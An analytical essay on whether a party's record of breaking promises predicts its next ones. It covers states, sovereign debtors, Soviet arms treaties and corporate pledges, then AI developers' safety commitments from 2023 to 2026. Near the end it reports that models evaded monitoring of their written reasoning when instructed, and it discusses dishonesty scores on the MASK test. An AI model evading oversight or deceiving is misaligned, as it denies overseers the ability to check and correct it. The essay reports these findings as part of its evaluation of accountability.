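Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), used government archives to compare two explanations of how leaders judge threats. Leaders might look at whether the other side carried out its earlier threats, or at its present power and how much it has at stake. His cases were the crises before the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. Press concluded that leaders judge threats by power and interests and give past conduct little weight.

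Leeds's results give some support to that approach, because changes in power predicted violations well. But neither her model nor Long's includes the violator's own record, so they cannot show which kind of evidence is better.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied to the sceptics that a crisis begins only after a challenger has decided that the other side might give way, so a reputation may already have had its effect. States with a strong reputation may face no crisis at all, so they would be missing from archives of crises. Interests and past conduct are also hard to separate, because observers often learn what a state cares about from what it has done. In a large set of disputes, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down before were more likely to face new challenges.

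This is good evidence that some challengers consider a state's record. It is weaker evidence that the record reliably predicted what the state would do, because a challenger may pick a state that backed down last time, only for it to fight. States that back down may also be weaker in ways that the available measures of power don't capture.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a state backed down because it cared little about the territory in question, its conduct is useful evidence about the next dispute over that territory but poor evidence about a dispute over its capital. Press would call this a judgement about interests and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would call it reputation, but they would make the same forecast.

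### Governments that default on their debts

Foreign borrowing comes closer to a direct test. Governments borrow repeatedly, each loan sets dates and amounts for repayment, and the interest rate reflects what lenders expect. A payment falls due almost every year, so a country that hasn't defaulted has kept its promises, whereas a country that hasn't violated an alliance may never have had to decide whether to honor one.

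In *Debt Intolerance* (2003), Reinhart, Rogoff and Savastano compiled a history of defaults and similar events for more than 100 countries going back to the 1820s. The same countries defaulted repeatedly. Since independence, Mexico had spent almost half its years in default or restructuring its debts, and Venezuela and Colombia almost 40%. India and Malaysia had never defaulted on their foreign debts.

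Repeat defaulters also get into trouble with debts that other countries carry easily. Mexico's foreign debt was 47% of its national income when it stopped paying in 1982. Reinhart and colleagues estimate that the safe level for some countries with a bad history may be as low as 15%. Two governments with the same debt can therefore pose very different risks, and their past defaults help show which is riskier.

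Some countries may default repeatedly because they have had weak tax systems and unstable governments all along. A default may also make the next one more likely, by damaging the banks and encouraging people to move their money abroad. Reinhart and colleagues think both explanations are right. Countries can escape the pattern, though usually slowly. France defaulted repeatedly between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries but has not done so since 1812, which is too long a period for regression to the mean to explain.

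*Reputation and International Cooperation* (Tomz, 2007) explains how lenders learn from these histories. It distinguishes three kinds of borrower: stalwarts, which pay in good times and bad; fair-weather borrowers, which pay only in good times; and lemons, which often default even when they could pay. Lenders change their opinion of a country when it behaves differently from how they expected it to in the economic conditions.

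An example with invented numbers shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose lenders think a new borrower is equally likely to be any of the three. Stalwarts pay with probability 0.98 in a good year and 0.90 in a bad one, fair-weather borrowers with probability 0.95 and 0.30, and lemons with probability 0.50 and 0.10. Bayes' rule gives these forecasts:

| What lenders have seen | Chance of payment in the next good year | Chance of payment in the next bad year |
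|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Payment in a good year | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Payment in a bad year | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Default in a bad year | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Default in a good year | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Paying in a bad year raises the predicted chance of payment in the next bad year by 27 percentage points, while paying in a good year raises it by only 7. A country that defaults in a bad year still looks fairly likely to pay in good years, because it may be a fair-weather borrower. But excusing the default completely would be a mistake, because the chance of payment in the next bad year falls to 0.23. Partners who discount violations in hard times, as LeVeck and Narang found allies do, can make this mistake if they expect more hard times.

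Tomz tested the theory on lending from the eighteenth century to the twentieth. New borrowers paid higher interest than those with a long record of payment, and their rates fell as they kept paying. In the Depression of the 1930s, when many governments defaulted, Argentina continued to pay and won over investors who had doubted it. A record of paying under such severe pressure was about the best evidence investors could have had, but it was out of date by 1982, when Argentina fell behind on its foreign debts.

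Lenders also respond to the size of a default. Cruces and Trebesch, in *Sovereign Defaults* (2013), calculated investors' losses in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Governments that imposed larger losses paid higher interest afterwards and waited longer before they could borrow again. Earlier researchers had mostly recorded only whether a country defaulted, and many had concluded that lenders soon stopped penalizing countries that had.

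The debt evidence is stronger than the alliance evidence for predicting conduct, because repeated defaults are what lenders want to forecast. But it covers only one kind of promise, and does not show whether a country that defaults on its debts is also likely to violate a disarmament treaty.

### Four Soviet arms treaties

The Soviet Union's arms agreements with the United States and others are a rough test of whether a state that breaks one treaty will break the next. Moscow secretly broke one 1972 treaty and openly broke another, but it largely carried out two later treaties that were more demanding.

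| Agreement | What Moscow did | How the United States could check |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Secretly expanded a programme to make germ weapons | No inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Built a large radar in a place the treaty did not allow | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991 | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 |
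| START I (1991) | Met the final limits on long-range nuclear weapons by 2001, after Russia had taken over the obligation | Satellites, inspections and exchanges of data |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans making and stockpiling germ weapons. Shortly after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a seemingly civilian organisation that employed thousands of people on weapons research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The scale of the programme became clearer after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

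The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it.

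The Soviet Union mostly complied with the INF Treaty, which required it to destroy a whole class of missiles, although anyone who knew in 1987 about both violations might reasonably have expected it to cheat. It destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors live beside a missile factory. However, it had quietly given similar missiles to its allies in eastern Europe before signing.

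A change of leader explains part of the difference. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Perhaps the missiles no longer mattered much to him, which fits the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that late arms treaties required less of states than they appeared to. But the germ-weapons programme continued under Gorbachev, so his government was breaking one treaty while it destroyed the missiles to comply with another. No single measure of its honesty could have predicted both.

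Inspection is another likely reason. A laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile factory with inspectors living next door. Visibility did not prevent the Krasnoyarsk radar, however, which was large enough that satellite photographs were bound to show it. In 2014, long after the INF inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then the country had a different government and different rivals, so its good record in 1991 was a poor guide to its conduct in 2014, just as its bad record on the 1972 treaties had been a poor guide to its compliance with the INF Treaty of 1987.

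American governments took the Soviet record as a reason for caution, but they still made agreements. In 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating several agreements, including the ban on biological weapons. Three years later it signed the INF Treaty, which required far more intrusive inspections than either 1972 treaty. Mattes found the same pattern in alliances between equals. In 1988 the administration also said it would not conclude a treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union had dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

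Breaking an agreement can also hurt a state outside treaty negotiations. Blandford argues that breaking security commitments has historically led other states to form hostile alliances, build up their weapons and refuse informal cooperation. A study that counted only the treaties a violator failed to obtain would miss this harm.

### Separate reputations for separate promises

Downs and Jones argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, each covering a different group of agreements. In their account, the burden of keeping an agreement rises and falls, and a state defects when that burden exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. A breach should therefore change expectations only about agreements that the same kind of pressure would make burdensome and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

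Suppose a government abandons a trade agreement during a recession. Its partners should worry about its other trade agreements, especially those it values less, because the next recession will strain them too. They have little reason to doubt a border treaty that recessions do not affect, or a trade agreement that the government values ten times as much and may be willing to keep even when doing so is much harder.

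The equivalent for a developer would be to group promises by what makes them hard to keep. If a developer broke a commitment by shortening its safety tests to release a model before a competitor, that would be strong evidence that it would also break a promise to delay a launch, because the same competition would make that promise hard to keep. It would be weaker evidence about a promise to label AI-generated images.

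The theory probably goes too far if it treats the groups as entirely separate, because some causes of unreliability affect everything a party does. For example, a leader may regard all promises as temporary, or an organisation may be too chaotic to keep track of what it agreed to. A forecaster can allow for this by counting evidence from other subjects but giving it less weight than evidence from the same subject.

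Suppose a forecaster starts from a Beta(6,4) distribution, with a base rate of 0.60 for keeping promises, and learns that a party has broken four promises in a row. If the next promise is of the same kind, her forecast falls to 6/14, or 0.43. If it is of a different kind and she counts each breach as a quarter of an observation, the four breaches count as one and her forecast is 6/11, or 0.55. If she gave the breaches no weight, as the strict version of Downs and Jones's view implies, her forecast would stay at 0.60.

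The right discount is hard to estimate because doing so requires data on many parties that have faced both kinds of promise. Dividing a record by subject also leaves fewer cases in each group. The Soviet Union's four treaties already divide into one without inspections, one that only satellites could check, and two with on-site inspections.

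## What companies in other industries did after earlier failures

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that American industrial sites that had often broken the law were less likely than others to keep a promise to police themselves. This is probably the closest test outside AI of whether a poor record predicts how a company will treat a voluntary commitment.

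Short and Toffel studied sites subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003. The sites made their commitments through the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which encourages companies to look for their own violations. A company that reports a violation promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another can avoid much of the fine. A company can easily promise to do this, so the researchers treated the commitment as symbolic until the site's compliance improved.

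Sites with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. Sites followed through more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

Close inspection helped while threats did not. One explanation is that a company can sometimes make a threat go away by promising something, so companies that have no intention of changing will promise too. Inspectors visit a company regardless of what it has promised. Short and Toffel put more weight on motives, and argue that some kinds of enforcement undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. On either explanation, a forecaster should ask what a company was trying to avoid when it made its promise.

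The record in this study is of obeying the law, which is not quite the same as keeping earlier promises. Some poor compliers may also have had old equipment or too little money, which would have made any promise about pollution hard to keep. Their records still help predict whether they would keep such a promise, but a new factory could improve their chances more than a change in attitude would. strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* describes a similar result from 2008, but that result comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, so it adds little independent support.

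### Responsible Care, a programme without inspectors

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme with almost no outside checking. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

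Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the ten principles and more than 100 management practices of its Responsible Care programme, but members set their own targets. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

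King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that American factories have to file. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

When the programme began, companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their line of business, or if their line of business polluted more than others. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, even in a model that allowed for lasting differences between companies.

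Dirty companies had good reasons to join. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member could point to the programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice. The programme also made companies look more alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Wang and colleagues suspected the opposite about the White House commitments, where the early signatories may have been the companies that the promises already suited. A signature alone is therefore poor evidence of reliability, because its meaning depends on who had most to gain by signing.

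Besides toxic emissions, Responsible Care's codes covered transport and emergency planning, and a company could have improved at both without changing its emissions. By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Those changes came too late to affect King and Lenox's results.

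King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's association, which twice gave its own assessment of a member to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that an industry might want that kind of discipline because much of the harm from one company's failure falls on the others.

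### Whether past offences predict later ones

Researchers have more data on repeated lawbreaking by companies than on repeated broken promises. In *Can Illegal Corporate Behavior Be Predicted?*, Baucus and Near (1991) used event-history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event varies over time and with a company's circumstances. Among the large American companies they studied, those with a history of wrongdoing were more likely to offend again. The likelihood of offending also varied by industry and was higher for bigger companies.

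A company's size makes the effect of its history harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies have one factory, half have 50, and every factory has a 2% chance of breaking the law in any year. A small company then has a 2% chance of at least one violation in a year, and a large one has a 64% chance. Of the companies that had a violation last year, 62% will have another this year, compared with 19% of those that had none. The record predicts well in this example only because companies with past violations are more likely to be large, since every factory is equally likely to break the law.

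Closer inspection can also make a company appear to get worse when its conduct hasn't changed. If a company commits ten violations every year, inspectors might find one in the first year, then three in the next because they watch it more closely after a conviction. To measure a company's disposition to violate rules, a researcher would need to count violations per factory and per inspection, and compare offenders with companies of similar size in the same industry.

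A company's record of minor violations, such as late forms and missing labels, may be a poor guide to whether it will commit a serious one. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* examined 80 American industrial organisations and found that serious environmental violations were more common in less profitable industries. Size, structure and ethical climate also mattered in combination with other conditions. None of these factors was associated with minor violations, which may be closer to random mistakes.

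Baucus and Near found that violations were most likely where resources were plentiful, which seems to conflict with the finding about profitability. But the two studies measured different things, and a growing market can still have thin profits. Even so, a forecaster should be wary of assuming that companies misbehave only when they are short of money.

Companies also reoffend outside the United States. *Corporate recidivism in emerging economies* followed 1,036 listed Chinese companies from 2001 to 2008 and concluded that a company's own past, the example of other companies and outsiders' judgements all affect whether it offends again. If the example of other companies matters, a company's record will predict its future conduct less well when its competitors change their behaviour.

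### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Climate targets are more like AI developers' promises, because companies choose them, announce them and usually face no legal penalty for missing them. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines whether companies met emissions targets that ended in 2020, using their answers to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. It includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. Of 1,041 companies, 633 met their targets, 88 missed at least one, and 320 stopped reporting on theirs without disclosing the result.

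Some of those 320 had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others had probably realized they were going to miss theirs. Where the target was for total emissions, the researchers could calculate the result from the company's own figures, and 63.2% of these companies would have missed. Applying that share to all 320 gives only a rough estimate, because some had other kinds of target, but it shows how much the base rate depends on how dropped targets are counted.

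| Treatment of the 320 companies that dropped their targets | Share of companies that met their targets |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% (633 of 721) |
| Assume that 63.2% of them missed | 72% (about 751 of 1,041) |
| Count them all as misses | 61% (633 of 1,041) |

The middle estimate is that about 290 companies missed their targets, and roughly 200 of them did not report it. The true number of dropped targets may be higher, because Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that stopped answering CDP.

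How companies failed also varied by industry. Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but about 39% of companies in that industry dropped theirs, so a count of admitted failures would make the industry look unusually reliable. Companies also dropped targets more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, though companies elsewhere may have reported their successes less accurately.

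Few outsiders noticed the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their targets, and only 26 of those 78 acknowledged the failure. The press covered three of the 88. In the earlier example with two types of company, hearing of no breach raised the forecast from 0.60 to 0.66. That example assumed that outsiders discover half of all breaches. If they discover only three in 88, the forecast rises only to 0.603.

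Missing a target did little visible harm to companies. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of press coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings did not fall either, except that one agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. Yet companies' press coverage and ratings had both improved when they first announced their targets.

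All three companies whose failures reached the press (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) had admitted them in their own reports. In the days around the coverage, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by about 4% and 6% respectively, relative to what the market's movement would predict, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to prove much, but if the public punishes only the failures that companies admit, companies will have an incentive to admit fewer of them.

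Other research suggests that 61% may be too high. According to slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara, companies met fewer than 40% of expired targets. Counting targets instead of companies, and including smaller targets, could explain some of the gap. Easy targets also inflate these rates. Bolay (2024) found that companies had already achieved 18% of targets in the year they set them, perhaps because they measured progress from a year when emissions were unusually high.

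Bolay also found that companies made more progress where targets covered total emissions, ran for longer or affected executives' pay. Companies generally made less progress towards more ambitious targets. Dahlmann and Branicki found that setting a target had no overall effect on emissions, but that ambitious, longer-term targets signalled a real intention to cut them. These findings are compatible because a company may miss a demanding target and still cut its emissions more than one that meets an easy target.

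### Missing one target and then the next

Jiang and colleagues followed companies to one deadline, so their results cannot show whether those that missed in 2020 will miss again. They found that companies that later dropped their targets had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Progress before a deadline therefore gives a forecaster some evidence about whether a company will drop its target.

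It is difficult to follow companies from one target to the next because they keep changing the targets. Callery and Kim (2023), in *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management*, found that companies changed about half of their active carbon targets before the target year, and that emissions were higher on average afterwards. Finnair's 2020 target disappeared from its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline replaced it with a promise to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

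A company can replace a target with one that looks tougher but requires less. In *Set & Done?*, Callery and Kim (2025) call such changes deceptive. For example, a company might replace a promise to cut emissions by 20% in five years with a promise to cut them by 30% in 15 years. The headline figure rises, but the average annual cut falls from four percentage points to two. A record that lists only the headline figure would show this as a stronger promise, so it should also include the starting year and the deadline.

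Two pledges have lasted long enough to show what happened at successive deadlines: the chocolate industry's Harkin-Engel Protocol and Coca-Cola's promise to put more recycled material in its bottles. In June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted to fund a label for chocolate made without child slavery. That September the industry signed the protocol, which two members of Congress had negotiated, and the label never became law.

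| Pledge | Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa, 2001 | Industry-wide standards to certify cocoa as free of the worst forms of child labour | July 2005 | Missed |
| Cocoa, 2005 | A certification system covering half the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana | July 2008 | Partly met: surveys had begun, but independent checking was incomplete |
| Cocoa, 2008 | A system covering both countries' cocoa sectors, with independent checks | End of 2010 | Missed |
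| Cocoa, 2010 | A 70% cut in the worst forms of child labour in both countries' cocoa sectors | 2020 | Missed |
| Coca-Cola, 1990 | Bottles with 25% recycled plastic | No firm deadline for all bottles | Introduced some, then gave up within a few years |
| Coca-Cola, 2009 | 25% of plastic for bottles from recycled or plant-based material | 2015 | Missed, at about 12% |
| Coca-Cola, 2018 | 50% recycled material in packaging | 2030 | Withdrawn in December 2024, at under 30% |
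| Coca-Cola, 2024 | 35% to 40% recycled material in its main packaging | 2035 | Not yet due |

The chocolate companies carried out the easier parts of the 2001 agreement. They issued public statements and helped found the International Cocoa Initiative, which works against child labour, but they did not certify the cocoa. Over the following years, "certification" also came to mean publishing survey results for whole regions, from which a buyer could learn nothing about a particular bag of beans.

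The 2010 target was easier to test because it concerned the number of children. The companies made the promise jointly with the governments of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, so they were not solely responsible for the result. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed farming households in the cocoa areas of both countries and reported in 2020 that the share of children doing child labour in cocoa had risen from 31% to 45% in ten years. The industry's World Cocoa Foundation replied that those who set the targets had not fully understood the problem and had not foreseen how much cocoa production would grow. This explanation is less convincing than it would have been in 2005, because the companies had nine years of experience when they agreed to the 2010 target.

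In the two-type example, a second costly failure lowers the forecast from 37.5% to 31%. Even 31% was probably too high for the cocoa industry after 2010, because each new promise depended on the same poor, scattered farms as the last.

Coca-Cola's record is harder to score. The company clearly missed its 2009 target. It lowered its 2018 target six years before the deadline, which counts as a withdrawal rather than a breach. A list of breaches would therefore include only the 2009 target, although the company also abandoned its first attempt and weakened its third. Recycled plastic often costs more than new plastic, and many countries collect too few bottles, which made the targets hard to meet. But these problems were already familiar from the 1990s, and a forecaster who knew about them would have had good reason to doubt both later targets.

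These cases are famous partly because the companies kept failing, so they cannot show how often a company that misses one target misses the next. A fair estimate would need a list of pledges compiled before anyone knew the results, so that it also included companies that failed once and then succeeded. No such list appears to exist for company pledges as a whole.

### Why cage-free egg pledges did better

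Among companies that promised to stop using eggs from caged hens and whose deadlines have passed, about nine in ten have kept the promise, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups that campaigns for these promises. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years and finished about two years early, although it buys around two billion eggs a year in the United States.

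That rate calls for some caution. It comes from campaigners, who want to show that their method works, though they also want to expose companies that have failed. It counts a small hotel group and a supermarket chain equally. Companies also chose their own deadlines, so those that expected little trouble probably chose early ones and entered the count first.

Large American supermarkets did much worse. Many had promised to switch to cage-free eggs by 2025, but in 2024 only about 40% of the country's laying hens lived outside cages, too few to supply all the companies that had made the promise. Kroger replaced its target with a lower one for 2030. Walmart was well short of its goal as the deadline approached, but it had made the goal depend on supply, price and customer demand. Such conditions make it hard to say that a company has broken its promise.

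The egg pledges generally did better than the cocoa and plastic pledges, probably because a company can keep an egg pledge by buying different eggs. McDonald's controls which eggs it orders and can check its invoices to see whether it has switched, whereas chocolate companies don't control what happens on hundreds of thousands of family farms. When Hershey promised something it could buy, cocoa certified under existing schemes, it reported meeting its 2020 target on time, even though the industry missed its child labour target that year. Specific deadlines cannot explain the difference, because all three kinds of pledge had them.

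Cost also affects whether companies keep a promise, and it differs even among companies that made the same one. Eggs are a small part of what a restaurant spends, and diners usually cannot choose a cheaper egg. A supermarket that stops selling eggs from caged hens may lose shoppers to one that still does. This probably explains much of the gap between McDonald's and the supermarkets.

Campaigners also kept up the pressure after companies had promised, by publishing each company's progress and running public campaigns against those that fell behind. The Harkin-Engel Protocol made the whole industry responsible, so no single company had clearly failed when the deadline passed. Jiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since companies that received more press coverage on emissions met their targets more often. But the press may write more about companies that take emissions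 seriously, so the comparison doesn't prove that coverage helped.

California, Massachusetts and several other states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens while many of the cage-free pledges were in effect, so some companies had to switch part of their supply regardless of their pledges. A kept pledge is better evidence about a company if no ban applied and its competitors still sold cheaper eggs.

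## What AI developers promised and did, 2023 to 2026

AI developers broke a few promises outright between 2023 and late 2026. More often, a company and its critics disagreed about what a promise meant, or the company had changed the promise before it applied. Developers also kept some promises that delayed a product or limited who could buy it. When a company holds back a model because its own published rules require it, it shows how it treats those rules. That is stronger evidence about its next promise than holding back a model during a scandal, even though the company may be acting just as carefully then.

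### Early promises and missed deadlines

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, but OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received the promised share. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it did.

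Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to report publicly on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one after that. Google described the March release as experimental, and the commitments set no deadline for reports.

xAI missed two deadlines for the same document. At Seoul it had promised a safety framework by February 2025, and it produced a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. It then gave itself until 10 May to finish and missed that date too, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). The second failure is more informative than the first, because xAI chose the date itself when it already knew how much work remained.

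In July, xAI still had not finished its framework when it released its Grok 4 model, and it published no safety results. xAI had never joined the White House commitments, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that at Seoul it had promised openness about its models' capabilities, inappropriate uses and risk assessments. In August, six months after the Seoul deadline, xAI published the framework and its first model card, a short safety report on a model.

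The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai, which made the same promise at Seoul, still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that give away their model weights, since their customers can build whatever safety controls they need. That may justify a different kind of framework, but Mistral had promised to publish one. Gallagher's account of broken commitments omits both companies and covers only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

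### Tests that should have affected a release

The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August contained a rare example of a numerical limit that anyone could check. The limit concerned MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the condition for releasing a model as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

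xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days later. The model scored 71.9%, and xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

The limit as quoted has no such exception. Gallagher says the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model of this kind. There is some support for this in the card, according to which xAI built the model to work inside programs that let it edit files and run code. xAI could respond that it introduced the framework as a description of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", but if that phrase applies to the whole document, xAI made no commitments in it.

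Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, used the company's documents to reach the same conclusion as Gallagher. Both the limit and the score come from xAI, so only the interpretation is in dispute. On the ordinary meaning of the words, xAI broke its commitment.

The breach may have done little harm. The LessWrong post, which is scathing about the framework in general, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe. But the circumstances seem like a bad sign for xAI's future compliance. xAI must have been close to releasing the coding model when it published the limit, and it could have exempted coding models in one sentence. Either nobody compared the model with the new rule, or somebody did and xAI released it anyway.

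A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. A single result that close could mean that xAI had begun to take the limit seriously, or it could be luck. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that tied release decisions to crossed thresholds.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, is harder to judge. OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with that rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

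OpenAI's defence is that the safeguards against misalignment applied only to models able to work on their own over long stretches. OpenAI says this model lacks that ability, but it also says it has no robust way to test for it. If OpenAI's reading is right, the promise depends on a measurement that OpenAI cannot reliably make, and a developer in that position could keep releasing models without the safeguards indefinitely. Two analysts, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, found the wording clear. OpenAI did raise the problem itself, though a long way into the report.

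Whether Google broke a commitment with its Deep Think update that same month depends on exactly what it had promised. Its framework called for new risk evaluations after a large gain in performance, but the passage Gallagher quotes does not call for publishing them.

If Google relied only on the older model's evaluations, as its first answer to the Midas Project suggested, it probably broke the promise in its framework, which covered large gains in performance as well as new models. If it ran additional evaluations, as it later said, it kept that promise, and the remaining complaint is that users had the mode for a week without published safety documentation. Nobody outside Google can say when the additional evaluations took place, so the case belongs under "unknown".

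### Separate frameworks for California's law

Anthropic had supported SB 53, but it left its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. To comply with the law, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before the law took effect in January 2026. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

Anthropic had not promised to submit the older policy, so it broke no commitment. But it could choose which of its promises California could enforce, and it chose the vaguer ones. A cautious lawyer would probably advise any client to do the same. If Anthropic could have been fined for violating any detail of the older policy, it might have written a shorter one.

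xAI kept to a single document. xAI (2025) issued a new version of its framework on 31 December, with much the same introduction and a statement that it complied with the California law. Breaking a threshold in that version could lead to a fine, which was not true when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1.

OpenAI followed Anthropic's approach in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document applied the relevant parts to its legal obligations. The new framework covers four kinds of risk, which are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers for all of these except manipulation, where OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory.

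The Midas Project's allegation in September 2026 concerns the next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, OpenAI assigned none of them a tier for any of the four risks and instead used its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI denies breaking the law.

The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports both sides. The framework says that the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". OpenAI undertakes to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model. On a strict reading, the missing tiers may therefore not be a breach.

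The missing assessment is a bigger problem for OpenAI. In the same document, the company says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers for each kind of risk before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI followed that process for Astra, it had assessed loss of control, and it had promised to publish details.

OpenAI published some relevant evidence. In the safety report on Astra, it said that models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to. The definition of tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to evade such monitoring reliably. OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older framework, which describes much the same abilities as tier 3 for cyberattacks. A court might decide that this was enough detail, or that a reader should not have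 to work out the tiers from scattered test results.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question. On 30 September California's Attorney General said he was monitoring AI companies' compliance with state law more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His November lawsuit against OpenAI is based instead on public nuisance and unfair competition.

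### Why four developers weakened their pause pledges

Anthropic dropped the best-known pause pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe its replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

Karnofsky and Kaplan gave reasons that call for different remedies. Karnofsky was concerned about the pressure on Anthropic to underrate its own models. An outside tester with the final say on thresholds could relieve that pressure, and Anthropic could have kept the pledge. Kaplan was worried about competitors, which an outside tester would not address. Addressing his concern would take similar pledges from competitors or a law that covered all developers.

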